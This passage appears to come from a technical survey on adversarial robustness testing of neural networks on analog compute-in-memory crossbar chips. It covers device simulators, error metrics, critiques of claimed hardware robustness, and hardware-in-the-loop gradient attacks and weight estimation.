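Anyone who can use the product can query the target without special equipment. But querying takes time, and the device can change while the attack runs. Lammie and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees only outputs cannot correct for drift unless they know when the chip was programmed.

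Reading the memory can also alter it. Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning in RRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory*, studied a test chip made with resistive memory (RRAM), in which a voltage forms or breaks a conducting path through each cell. They stressed the cells with a high voltage of 1.3 V, and when they put the measured changes into a simulated CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy fell from 87% to 66%. At the much lower voltages the chip normally uses for reading, the cells barely changed in over 250 seconds. A full run of Square Attack can take millions of queries, so it makes sense to measure accuracy on unattacked images before and after.

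The last level is the hardest for an outsider to reach. Lammie and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of every layer through their chip's own software, and estimated the weights stored in each crossbar from 2,000 multiplications. A manufacturer can do the same, but anyone else would have to probe the circuit or use a side channel, which is a physical trace of the computation such as power use, electromagnetic emission, timing or heat. Crossbars may be prone to leaking information this way because their currents depend directly on the data.

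The evidence for such leaks in analog chips is still thin. Sorrentino and colleagues review two studies, both based on simulated power traces. One recovered the order of the layers and the sizes of the filters in a small network from the power use of an RRAM design. In the other, power profiles helped an attacker craft adversarial examples without any training data. The strongest measured result in this part of their survey comes from a digital accelerator, where an attack called MERCURY recovered a network's architecture with an error rate below 1%. Knowing the architecture gives an attacker much less information than knowing the signals in every layer, so few outsiders could plausibly reach this level today. Testing at this level is still useful because a device that withstands a sound attack here is unlikely to fall to a weaker attacker.

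A hardware-in-the-loop attack runs the target chip at every step. Researchers use the term loosely. Roy and colleagues, for example, apply it to attacks on a simulated crossbar, even when the crossbar doesn't match the target.

### Building a simulator from circuit equations

A simulator of a crossbar chip runs the trained network but replaces each exact matrix multiplication with an imperfect one. It first divides the work among crossbars as the chip would. A layer with 576 inputs and 64 outputs needs nine 64 × 64 crossbars. If the weights have 16 bits and each cell stores four, the chip also splits every weight into four slices and stores them in separate crossbars, so the layer needs 36. The inputs arrive four bits at a time, in four steps. The chip then combines the partial results according to their place value, just as 47 × 3 can be calculated by adding 120 and 21. An error in the top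 slice of a weight therefore counts 4,096 times as much as the same error in the bottom slice.

The simulator must then estimate each crossbar's errors. Solving the circuit equations for every wire, transistor and memory cell is the most direct method, but it is far too slow for a whole network. In *GENIEx*, Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues (2020) solved the circuit for a large sample of voltages and conductances, then trained a small neural network to predict the results. Roy and colleagues used GENIEx to model the crossbars in their experiments.

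For a 64 × 64 crossbar, the small network takes 4,160 inputs (64 voltages and 4,096 conductances), passes them through 500 hidden units and returns the ratio of the ideal current to the actual current for each column. A network this simple is bad at multiplying its inputs together, but ordinary arithmetic gives the ideal currents exactly, so the network only has to learn the distortion. If the ideal current is 4.0 µA and the predicted ratio is 1.05, the simulated current is 4.0 / 1.05, or about 3.81 µA.

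Many of the training examples have mostly zero inputs and weights, because slicing numbers into small pieces produces many zeros. A model trained only on examples with few zeros could be wrong for much of what a real network sends through the crossbar.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared GENIEx with a simpler model that includes the resistance of the wires and drivers but treats each cell as an ideal resistor. In a real cell, current rises more than proportionally with voltage, which partly offsets the loss along the wires. The simpler model omits this effect and overestimated the accuracy loss of a 16-bit network by about 12 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. An attacker who relied on it would prepare for a more distorted device than the one GENIEx describes.

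GENIEx was checked against circuit simulations, so it repeats any errors in how they model a manufactured crossbar. It also leaves out read noise and drift, so the same voltages and conductances always give the same output. An attack test that uses GENIEx therefore shows how a network behaves under repeatable errors, but not under random ones.

### The non-ideality factor

Chakraborty and colleagues measure the overall size of the errors with the non-ideality factor (NF), the average relative gap between the ideal and actual outputs:

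NF = average of (I_ideal − I_actual) / I_ideal

Suppose the two columns of a crossbar should output 4.0 and 2.5 µA but instead output 3.8 and 2.4 µA. The relative errors are 0.2/4.0 = 0.05 and 0.1/2.5 = 0.04, and the non-ideality factor (NF) is their average, 0.045.

Roy and colleagues simulated three crossbars. The NF was 0.07 for a 64 × 64 crossbar whose cells had a resistance of 300 kilohms when fully switched on. With 100-kilohm cells, it was 0.14 for a 32 × 32 crossbar and 0.26 for a 64 × 64 one. Cells with a lower resistance draw more current, and larger crossbars have longer wires, so both increase the voltage lost along the wires.

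The NF is convenient for ranking similar crossbars, but it is an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the second column had given 2.625 µA instead of 2.4 µA, it would have been 5% too high while the first was 5% too low, and the NF would have been zero. Read noise can also average out.

It can also understate the effect on the network, because representing negative weights by subtracting one column's current from another's can magnify relative errors. If the two columns should give 4.0 and 3.8 µA, the intended difference is 0.2 µA. If the first current falls by 5% and the second by 4%, the difference becomes 3.80 − 3.648 = 0.152 µA, which is 24% too low.

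A length-based measure avoids the cancellation. *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (Fang and Wang, 2026) treats a layer's outputs as a vector and divides the length of the error by the length of the correct output. For the columns at 3.8 and 2.625 µA, the error vector is (−0.2, +0.125) µA, with a length of 0.236 µA, and the correct output has a length of 4.72 µA. The distortion is therefore 0.05, whereas the NF was zero.

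### Fitting a simulator to a chip

The other approach starts from measurements. The designers program many cells to known values and record how far each one lands from its target, which gives the weight noise. Reading the same cells repeatedly gives the read noise, and repeated measurements at the end of each column give the output noise. The simulator then draws weight noise once for each simulated chip, and draws new read and output noise as it runs. Lammie and colleagues built their model of IBM's chip this way.

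Wei and colleagues based their simulator's errors on measurements of a real RRAM chip, in which each converter adds up nine cells at a time. They sent 256 random input patterns through each group of nine and fitted the value each cell effectively contributed. For example, a stored 1 might act like 0.9 and a stored 0 like 0.1. These effective values became the fixed part of the simulator's errors, and the error left over from the fit became the varying part. The measurements covered ten modules with eight converters each.

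The 80 converters differed from one another. On ImageNet, a simulated network failed when all eight converters in a module shared the same settings. With separate settings for each converter, it scored 82%, compared with 83% without the noise. If converters on one chip differ this much, an attacker who models an average converter could easily be wrong about a particular one.

Some of the errors also went in only one direction. In one configuration that Wei and colleagues describe, about 90% of sums that should have been 6 came out as 5. The designers accepted this because small sums are much more common. A simulator that modelled this error as random noise centred on 6 might get the size of the error about right, but it would sometimes produce a 7.

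Fitted simulators are prone to this mistake because it is easy to label everything unexplained as noise. Circuit-based simulators have the opposite weakness, because they reproduce the pattern of the errors their designers thought of and omit other errors. But they can be ready before a chip exists. The two approaches can also be combined. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a model like GENIEx could be trained on chip measurements instead of circuit simulations.

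### Validating the simulator

Validation should begin with single cells and end with attacks, because agreement at a later stage can be accidental if the earlier stages don't match.

The tester first compares the spread of the noise distributions at each conductance level, since cells holding large weights may behave differently from cells holding small ones. The tester also checks several converters.

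The next test compares matrix products, using inputs taken from the actual network. A scatter plot of simulated against measured outputs isn't enough, because it can hide the difference between repeatable error and noise. Suppose the correct result for one input is 4.0 µA. On four runs, the chip gives 3.82, 3.78, 3.81 and 3.79, and the simulator gives 4.23, 3.81, 4.17 and 3.79. The average size of the error is 0.20 µA in both cases. But the chip's results average 3.80 and the simulator's 4.00, so the chip's error is almost entirely repeatable and the simulator's is all noise. Repeating the same inputs many times separates the two kinds of error.

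The third comparison is accuracy on unattacked images. The chip's accuracy should fall within the range from many simulated chips with the same time since programming. The times should match because drift can lower accuracy considerably. In simulations by Lammie and colleagues, accuracy fell from 87.1% just after programming to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week. The tester should also compare the labels image by image, since the real and simulated chips can have the same accuracy but label some images differently.

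Last, the tester runs the same adversarial examples on the simulator and the chip, over a range of perturbation budgets, and checks whether the same images fail. Some of the examples should come from attacks that query or measure the chip itself. If they all came from the simulator, even a close match could hide weaknesses that exist only on the chip.

### The structure of an error matters as well as its size

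A simulator used for testing is often also used for hardware-aware training, in which the network trains with simulated device errors so that it learns to tolerate them. Fang and Wang tested which errors this training can compensate for. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 for a simulated device with several types of error at once. Without compensation, these errors reduced its accuracy to 35.77%. They then varied one type of error at a time and kept the others fixed.

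| Structure of the error | Example | Could training compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a random amount | Read noise | Yes |
| Multiplies each weight by a factor | Programming variation, drift | Yes |
| Scales the inputs, depending on their overall level | Simplified wire resistance | Yes |
| Freezes some weights | Stuck cells | Only if enough working weights remained |
| Depends on weights and inputs in a tangled, nonlinear way | Detailed wire resistance | No, the gradients became erratic |
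| Turns the output into steps | Converter rounding | No, the useful gradient was zero |

Large errors from the first two groups sharply reduced the accuracy of an unprepared network, but training recovered nearly all of the loss. The two rows on wire resistance are the clearest evidence that structure matters. Both cover the same physical effect, but the network could adapt to the simplified model and not to the detailed one.

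Fang and Wang explain the difference by whether the gradient during training points in a consistent direction on average, varies by a manageable amount from step to step, and does not vanish. The main problem with the detailed wire model was that the gradient varied too much between steps, while the main problem with rounding was that it vanished.

"No" in the table means that plain gradient training failed, but the error itself may be harmless. With 8-bit converters, a network trained without rounding still scored 89.36% when it ran with rounding. Training with rounding, with an artificial gradient substituted for that of the rounding step, gave 89.28%. With 2-bit converters on CIFAR-100, even the artificial gradient didn't prevent a collapse.

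The study covers one architecture and two related sets of images, with no physical chip, and Fang and Wang do not claim that their limits apply elsewhere. It also includes no adversarial attacks. But attackers use gradients too, so a detailed wire model or a rounding step could plausibly cause gradient masking.

Fang and Wang suggest that a simplified model of the device can be more useful in training than a realistic one, because the network can learn from it. A network trained on a simplified model will tend to look robust on that model, so its robustness needs testing on a more faithful one or on the chip.

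## Why attacks crafted in software overstate a device's robustness

The four-weight classifier used earlier to explain FGSM can also show how an attack loses strength between the ideal model and a device. Its ideal weights are (0.5, −1.0, 0.25, 0.75), and the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2) has a margin of 0.20. Suppose that programming errors leave a crossbar holding (0.4, −1.1, −0.05, 0.75) instead, and that an offset in its output circuit raises the constant b from 0.20 to 0.47. Then

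margin = 0.4 × 0.4 − 1.1 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.47 = 0.20

The device classifies the unattacked input correctly, with the same margin as the ideal model.

A software-crafted attack follows the signs of the ideal weights. It lowers the first, third and fourth inputs by ε and raises the second. But the device's third weight is negative, so lowering the third input raises the score slightly. The device's margin falls by

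ε × (0.4 + 1.1 − 0.05 + 0.75) = 2.20ε

A hardware-aware attacker who knows the device's weights raises the third input instead, and the margin falls by

ε × (0.4 + 1.1 + 0.05 + 0.75) = 2.30ε

With ε = 0.09, the software-crafted attack leaves a margin of 0.002 and fails, while the hardware-aware attack brings the margin to −0.007 and succeeds. A tester who ran only the software-crafted attack would wrongly call the device robust at this budget.

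The device is slightly more robust than the ideal model on this input. The ideal model's label flips at a budget of 0.080 and the device's at 0.087. The software-crafted attack doesn't flip the device's label until 0.091, so over a third of the apparent improvement comes from using the wrong attack.

The loss of strength depends on how many signs the attacker gets wrong and how much those inputs matter. Each wrong sign weakens the attack by twice the damage that input could have done, because the input now raises the margin by the amount it should have lowered it. Errors flip the signs of small weights most easily, so the loss is usually modest in a linear classifier. In a deep network, the gradient passes through many layers, each with its own errors, so more signs can change. If all the inputs mattered equally and 20% of the signs were wrong, the attack would lose 40% of its strength. The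 attacker would need about 1.7 times the budget to do the same damage, so the device would look about 1.7 times as robust as it is.

### Software-crafted attacks on three simulated crossbars

Roy and colleagues measured how much software-crafted attacks weaken on full networks. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. ResNets are a standard family of image classifiers, and the number in each name is its layer count. They ran each network on the three simulated resistive crossbars described earlier, with non-ideality factors (NF, the average relative error in the output currents) of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.26.

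The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly when the attacker assumed exact digital arithmetic. The PGD attacker knew all the weights and took 30 steps. The substitute attacker did not know the weights, so it collected the network's output scores, trained three other networks to imitate them, and ran PGD on those networks. Square Attack used up to 1,000 queries to the digital network, or 500 on ImageNet.

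| Software-crafted attack | Ideal model | NF 0.07 | NF 0.14 | NF 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10**, no attack | 92.44 | 90.35 | 90.42 | 88.34 |
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 19.64 | 17.56 | 46.12 | 54.98 |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 8.51 | 17.22 |
| Substitutes, ε = 4/255 | 18.91 | 17.15 | 26.60 | 30.35 |
| Square Attack, ε = 4/255 | 9.29 | 36.47 | 73.79 | 71.18 |
| **CIFAR-100**, no attack | 71.42 | 63.89 | 62.44 | 55.48 |
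| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 5.78 | 6.53 | 24.22 | 28.47 |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 4.55 | 8.27 |
| Substitutes, ε = 4/255 | 9.88 | 8.03 | 11.95 | 12.59 |
| Square Attack, ε = 4/255 | 2.76 | 32.33 | 43.59 | 38.12 |
| **ImageNet**, no attack | 69.56 | 65.20 | 64.90 | 62.50 |
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4.50 | 10.30 |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Square Attack, ε = 4/255 | 35.70 | 49.20 | 55.40 | 53.10 |

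On CIFAR-10, PGD with ε = 1/255 left the ideal model with 19.64% accuracy and the most nonideal crossbar with 54.98%. The crossbar seems to have gained 35 percentage points of robustness while losing four points of accuracy on unperturbed images.

Roy and colleagues describe how a crossbar's errors lower accuracy by causing some mistakes, but also raise it by stopping some attacks from transferring. On the crossbar with an NF of 0.07, PGD and the substitute attack transferred almost completely, so accuracy stayed close to the ideal model's. On the other two crossbars, the failed transfers outweighed the extra mistakes.

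These budgets are very small compared with the 8/255 at which researchers usually test CIFAR-10 networks. Even the most nonideal crossbar's accuracy fell to 17.22% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On ImageNet at the same budget, it classified five images in 1,000 correctly.

The largest apparent gains came under Square Attack. The crossbar with an NF of 0.14 kept 73.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.29% for the ideal model. Because this attack uses no gradients, Roy and colleagues concluded that the hardware protects the network by changing its classifications directly.

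The crossbar's apparent robustness may instead come from how the attack worked. The attack stopped searching as soon as the digital network mislabelled the image, so many of its examples probably lay just past that network's decision boundary, where small errors can easily bring back the correct label. In the same study, rounding the input images to 4 bits without a crossbar gave an accuracy of 75.85%, which fits this explanation.

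They also compared the crossbars with stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero. It kept 64.26% accuracy against PGD at 1/255, more than any crossbar, but lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly 13 points. The attacker didn't know about these defences either, so their scores are inflated in the same way as the crossbars'.

### What happened when the attacker used the crossbar

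Roy and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the simulated crossbar. For PGD, the attacker ran each image through the crossbar but computed the derivatives as if the multiplications were exact. For the substitute attack, the attacker trained the three networks on the crossbar's scores instead of the digital network's. The table compares the two kinds of attack on the crossbar with an NF of 0.26.

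| Dataset and attack | Ideal model | Crossbar, software-crafted | Crossbar, hardware-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 1/255 | 19.64 | 54.98 | 28.84 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 2/255 | 0.51 | 17.22 | 1.87 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, ε = 1/255 | 5.78 | 28.47 | 9.73 |
| ImageNet, PGD, ε = 1/255 | 0.40 | 10.30 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, substitutes, ε = 4/255 | 18.91 | 30.35 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100, substitutes, ε = 4/255 | 9.88 | 12.59 | 2.17 |

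The crossbar's advantage over the ideal model on CIFAR-10 shrank from 35.34 points to 9.20 at 1/255, and from 16.71 to 1.36 at 2/255. On ImageNet it shrank from 9.90 points to 0.40, which is four images out of 1,000.

Roy and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that nonidealities help even when the attacker has full knowledge of the hardware. That may be partly true, since the device in the four-weight example was also slightly more robust than its ideal model. But the attacker's gradients were approximate, and a more accurate attack could have reduced accuracy below 28.84%, so that figure is an upper limit on the crossbar's robust accuracy.

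The substitute attack did even more damage, leaving the crossbar with 1.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the attacker needed only its output scores. The same kind of attack left the ideal model with 18.91%. That figure greatly overstates the ideal model's robustness at 4/255, because PGD with access to the weights had already reduced its accuracy to 0.51% at half that budget. The difference between 1.27% and 18.91% therefore doesn't mean that the crossbar is less robust than the ideal model.

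The substitutes trained on the crossbar's scores may simply have been better substitutes. Attacks made with them also lowered the nearly ideal crossbar's accuracy (NF of 0.07) on CIFAR-10 to 1.95%, compared with 17.15% for attacks made with substitutes trained on digital scores. They had no such advantage on CIFAR-100, where the same crossbar's accuracy was 8.54% under these attacks and 8.03% under those made with the digitally trained substitutes. Roy and colleagues don't explain the difference.

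Square Attack is harder to compare because on the crossbar it had only 30 queries per image and a larger budget of 8/255. Under those conditions, the crossbar with an NF of 0.14 kept 66.60% accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the ideal model kept 67.50%. The crossbar no longer had the large advantage it had shown against the software-crafted version. But with only 30 queries, the attack failed on two thirds of the images even against an ordinary undefended network, so 66.60% is a poor estimate of the crossbar's robustness and isn't directly comparable with the earlier 73.79%.

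### When the attacker has the wrong hardware

The attacker's hardware may also differ from the target's. Roy and colleagues built PGD examples on the crossbar with an NF of 0.26 and tested them on all three crossbars. The next table gives each crossbar's accuracy on these examples at ε = 1/255, next to its accuracy on examples built on the ideal model.

| Target crossbar | CIFAR-10, built on ideal model | CIFAR-10, built on NF 0.26 | CIFAR-100, built on ideal model | CIFAR-100, built on NF 0.26 |
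|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF 0.07 | 17.56 | 43.45 | 6.53 | 28.21 |
| NF 0.14 | 46.12 | 31.78 | 24.22 | 10.86 |
| NF 0.26 | 54.98 | 28.84 | 28.47 | 9.73 |

On the crossbar with an NF of 0.07, knowing the wrong hardware was worse than knowing none. The attack built on the wrong crossbar left 43.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the attack that ignored the hardware left 17.56%. (The text of the study gives 0.60% for the second figure, but in its results table that number belongs to ImageNet.)

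Building the attack for a different crossbar still helped the attacker on the crossbar with an NF of 0.14. It reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 46.12% to 31.78%, almost as low as on the crossbar the attack was built for.

The NF values may explain why the two cases differ. The ideal model, with an NF of zero, is much closer to the target at 0.07 than the attacker's crossbar at 0.26 is. The target at 0.14 is about equally far from both, and it has the same type of cell as the attacker's crossbar. Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern in the substitute attack. Substitutes trained on the crossbar at 0.14 worked better against the one at 0.26 than substitutes trained on the one at 0.07 did.

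This is only a rough guide, because two devices can have the same NF and quite different errors. A tester in this experiment who relied only on the wrong crossbar would have judged the device closest to ideal to be the most robust of the three.

A different mismatch arises when the attacker has the chip's weights but not its analog-to-digital converters (ADCs). *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune* (2021) examines a chip whose network has been retrained to suit the errors of that chip's ADCs. It tests the chip against three sets of adversarial examples, one built on the original digital network, one on a digital copy of the retrained network, and one with the help of a second chip.

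Even the attacker who copied the retrained weights left accuracy fairly high, because a digital copy doesn't reproduce the converter errors. Digital examples transferred less well as the converters varied more. Accuracy on transferred examples also depended on the network architecture, at about 86% for DenseNet-40 and 64% for VGG-8. All three attacks use examples crafted on something other than the target chip, so high accuracy could mean either that the chip is robust or that the attacker didn't reproduce its converter errors.

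### Do nonidealities defend a network by disturbing its gradients?

Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) argued in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* that nonidealities interfere with computing the exact gradient. *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight*, an early version of the study by Roy's group, makes the same claim.

Bhattacharjee and Panda simulated crossbars of 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 cells, with resistance in the wires and drivers and a random 10% variation in each cell's conductance. They did not retrain the networks to tolerate these errors. In their software-inputs-on-hardware (SH) tests, the attacker crafts the examples in software. In their hardware-inputs-on-hardware (HH) tests, the attacker builds them from the loss of the simulated crossbar network.

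They measured adversarial loss, which is accuracy without an attack minus accuracy under attack, and treated a smaller loss as greater robustness. The table shows the loss in percentage points for VGG8, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 under PGD with ε = 8/255. The same attack on the ideal model caused a loss of 83.97 points.

| Crossbar size | SH (software-crafted) | HH (hardware-aware) |
|---|---|---|
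| 16 × 16 | 75.29 | 71.97 |
| 32 × 32 | 74.10 | 71.55 |
| 64 × 64 | 70.58 | 67.38 |

Every crossbar loses less accuracy under attack than the ideal model, and the largest crossbar, which has the most wire resistance, loses the least. But a network that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose. Suppose an attack cuts an ideal model's accuracy from 88% to 4% and a crossbar's from 72% to 4% (invented figures). The crossbar's loss is 16 points smaller, although both networks classify the same share of attacked images correctly. Bhattacharjee and Panda also found that larger crossbars had lower accuracy without an attack, so this effect could explain at least part of the pattern in the table.

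Adversarial loss, the drop in accuracy under attack, can make an inaccurate network look robust. Bhattacharjee and Panda acknowledge this in *SwitchX* (2020), their later paper on networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They point out that a network that guesses at random on CIFAR-10 scores about 10% with or without an attack, so its adversarial loss is zero and it would count as perfectly robust.

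The hardware-aware attack (HH) did less damage than the software-crafted one (SH) on every crossbar in the table, by about three points. On CIFAR-100 the gap was about seven points. The SH examples stayed within the same budget and fooled the same crossbar more often, so more damaging inputs existed and the HH attack failed to find them. Bhattacharjee and Panda describe the CIFAR-100 gap as greater robustness to HH, but it can't be a measure of the device's robustness.

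The cause of that failure is unclear. In this simulation, the errors don't depend on the input voltages, so each crossbar network is an ordinary network with altered weights, and backpropagation should give its exact gradient. The simulator may have drawn new cell variations between building the examples and testing them, in which case the attacker in effect built them on a different chip. The attack may also have had the same weaknesses as PGD on the ideal model, such as vanishing gradients in the cross-entropy loss.

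The mathematical argument for a defence is short. Write I(x) for the ideal output current and γ(x) for the amount by which the device falls short of it. The device's output is then I(x) − γ(x). Treating the loss as roughly equal to the output current, Bhattacharjee and Panda write the attacker's change to the input as

ideal model: ε · sign(∇ₓI)
device: ε · sign(∇ₓ(I − γ))

The two changes differ, and they take this as the reason why nonidealities protect the network.

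In the four-weight example, the gradient of γ is the ideal weights minus the device's weights, or (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0). The gradient of I − γ is therefore the device's weights, (0.4, −1.1, −0.05, 0.75). An attacker who uses this gradient gets the stronger attack, which lowers the margin by 2.30ε. So the formula explains why a software-crafted attack loses strength on the device, but it gives no reason to expect an attack that uses the device's own gradient to be weak.

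Larger errors also don't necessarily make a network more robust. Suppose that every weight in the ideal classifier, and its constant, shrank by 10%, which would change every output by 10%. The margin would fall from 0.20 to 0.18, and the effect of an attack from 2.5ε to 2.25ε, so the label would still flip at ε = 0.08.

Some nonidealities, such as converter rounding and run-to-run noise, can cause gradient masking, but a different attack may still find adversarial examples. The substitute attack by Roy and colleagues took no gradients from the crossbar and reduced its accuracy to 1.27%.

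*SwitchX* reports results that go against the idea that more error means more protection. The method stores each block of weights so that most of its cells are in their high-resistance state, which reduces the currents and therefore the errors. On 32 × 32 crossbars and CIFAR-10, Bhattacharjee and Panda report that accuracy rose by about 10 points without an attack and by 2 to 5 points under FGSM, whereas accuracy under attack should have fallen if the errors were protecting the network. Larger crossbars also did worse, and here the paper plots the changes in ordinary accuracy and in accuracy under attack separately instead of subtracting one from the other. Under PGD, the hardware-aware attack was clearly the stronger one this time, as expected. The networks differ from those in the earlier paper, so these results don't directly refute it, but the earlier pattern evidently doesn't hold in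 general.

*Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda, 2021) repeats the crossbar results and extends the idea to ordinary digital memory. Memory cells with six transistors make more errors at low voltage than cells with eight, so designers can mix the two to control how many errors enter each layer of a network. The researchers tried different mixtures in one layer at a time, attacked each version with FGSM, and kept the layers and mixtures that gave the highest accuracy under attack. The resulting networks lost less accuracy under FGSM than networks without memory errors.

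But the attacker computed gradients without the memory errors, both when the researchers chose the design and when they tested it. The search therefore favoured designs to which this particular attack transferred poorly. An attacker who included the errors in the gradient might do much better, but the experiment didn't test this.

### What later studies added

A designer concerned with security would start from an adversarially trained network. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, found that such networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when run on two of the same simulated crossbars. On the crossbar with an NF of 0.26, with no attack, ordinary networks lost an average of 6.4 points of accuracy and adversarially trained ones lost 10.3. The crossbar's errors distorted the later layers more in the adversarially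 trained networks, and these layers have the most influence on the final scores.

Under software-crafted attacks, the crossbars reduced robust accuracy at small budgets and raised it at large ones. The gain reached 20 to 30 points against Square Attack at ε = 16/255, and was 5 to 10 points against PGD once the attacker's budget exceeded the one used in training. This pattern fits the two opposing effects that Roy and colleagues described. A small attack often fails even on the ideal model, so the crossbar mostly adds mistakes. A large attack usually succeeds on the ideal model, so its failure to transfer to the crossbar raises accuracy. Tao and colleagues did not test hardware-aware attacks. They note that such attacks greatly reduced the gain in the earlier study, so the gain of 20 to 30 points may also shrink under them.

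Other researchers have designed attacks that exploit the hardware's nonidealities. *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (2023) presents two attacks, VADER and EFI, that exploit the natural variation between resistive memory cells. Both succeeded almost 100% of the time and outperformed conventional attacks that ignored the hardware. *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator* builds attacks from conductance variation and permanently faulty cells, and also considers an attacker who creates or worsens such faults. That attacker can do more than change the input, so results for this case are not comparable with robust accuracy at a given ε.

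Lammie and colleagues noted in 2024 that none of the earlier analog studies they cited had been verified on real analog in-memory hardware. In their tests on a phase-change memory (PCM) chip, attacks built using the chip itself did more damage than attacks built using its simulator.

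## Computing gradients through a physical device

A chip built for inference, which means running an already trained network, takes in an image and returns scores. It has no circuits for backpropagation, so an attacker who wants to run PGD on the chip has to get the gradient some other way. Usually, the device runs the forward pass, from the image to the scores, and ordinary software runs the backward pass, from the loss back to the image.

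### The hardware-in-the-loop procedure

A typical layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W to get y = Wa, and then a step called a ReLU sets every negative entry of y to zero. If r is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to its input is

∇ₐL = Wᵀ(s · r)

where s is 1 for every entry of y that was positive and 0 for the others, and the dot multiplies entry by entry. Backpropagation repeats this calculation for each layer, starting from the scores. It needs the scores, the values inside each layer, and the weights. An attacker with access to the inside of the device can read the scores and internal values directly, and can look up or estimate the weights. The attack then runs as follows:

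1. Send the current image through the device. At the start, this is the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. Record the input to every layer and the final scores.
3. Put these values into a software copy of the network, replacing the ones that the copy would have calculated.
4. Compute the loss from the device's scores and backpropagate it through the copy. Wherever the device does something that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, use an approximate one.
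5. Move the image by one PGD step and project it back into the budget.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the planned number of steps, and check on the device whether the final image fools it.

For step 3, Lammie and colleagues pass random inputs through the software copy, which makes the software build the record of operations that backpropagation needs. They then overwrite that record's contents with the values from the chip.

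The recorded values help even if the attacker's weights are slightly wrong. Suppose a unit's value before the ReLU is 0.03 in the ideal model and −0.02 on the device. The unit is on and passes its gradient back in the ideal model, but it is off on the device, so a very small change to the image has no effect through it. Using the recorded value, the attacker correctly sets s to 0 for this unit. Roy and colleagues used recorded values with the ideal weights, and that was enough to remove most of the apparent robustness of their simulated crossbars.

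The procedure is slow because each new image depends on the gradient from the previous one. The chip therefore can't start on the next image before finishing the current one, as it normally would to save time. If the weights drift during the attack, the attacker may have to estimate them again.

### Approximate derivatives

The converter in the earlier crossbar example records only multiples of 0.6 µA, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Exact backpropagation would multiply the gradient by this zero, and the attacker couldn't use the result to choose a perturbation.

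A straight-through gradient keeps the rounding in the forward pass but treats its derivative as 1 in the backward pass. The true derivative is 0 between steps and undefined at each step, but the average slope over whole steps is 1. For example, as the current rises by 1.8 µA, from just above 3.9 µA to just above 5.7 µA, the reading goes up three steps, from 4.2 to 6.0, which is also a rise of 1.8.

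The general version of this idea is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018 to attack defences that block gradients. If a layer f has no useful derivative, the attacker uses f in the forward pass and the derivative of a smooth approximation g in the backward pass. A straight-through gradient is the special case g(x) = x.

The approximation misleads the attacker when g and f respond differently to a change in the input. Suppose the converter cannot record more than 6 µA and the current is 7 µA. Small changes to the current do not change the reading, but a straight-through gradient treats them as fully effective. The attacker can fix this by setting the derivative to zero outside the converter's range. Very coarse rounding is harder to fix, because a change within the budget may be too small to change any rounded value in the layer.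 Errors also build up across many such layers, because the backward pass multiplies their approximate derivatives together.

A quick check is to move the image a short distance along the computed gradient and run it on the device. If the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 0.10 and the measured loss rises by only 0.01, the approximation is poor at that point.

### Estimating the weights a device holds

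The weights in a crossbar differ from the ones its owner tried to program, but an attacker who can apply known voltages and read the output currents can work out the actual weights. The attacker fits the conductances of each column separately, usually by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured currents.

Suppose the chip tried to set the two cells in a column to 10 and 20 µS, but the second settled at 18 µS. The attacker applies three pairs of voltages and gets slightly noisy readings.

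| Voltages | Measured current | Current predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 V, 0 V | 2.06 µA | 2.02 µA |
| 0 V, 0.2 V | 3.66 µA | 3.62 µA |
| 0.2 V, 0.2 V | 5.60 µA | 5.64 µA |

Using only the first two rows, the attacker would divide each current by 0.2 V and get 10.3 and 18.3 µS. Those values predict 5.72 µA for the last row, which is 0.12 µA too high. The least-squares fit divides this disagreement equally among the three readings and gives

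G₁ = (5/3)(2 × 2.06 − 3.66 + 5.60) = 10.1 µS
G₂ = (5/3)(−2.06 + 2 × 3.66 + 5.60) = 18.1 µS

Both estimates are now within 0.1 µS of the true values, and the attacker knows that the second cell is well below its target.

The number of different inputs must be at least the number of rows, and further inputs average out the noise. On a crossbar with 256 rows, the 2,000 multiplications that Lammie and colleagues used come to almost eight per row. Each input produces a reading from every column at once, so more columns do not require more inputs.

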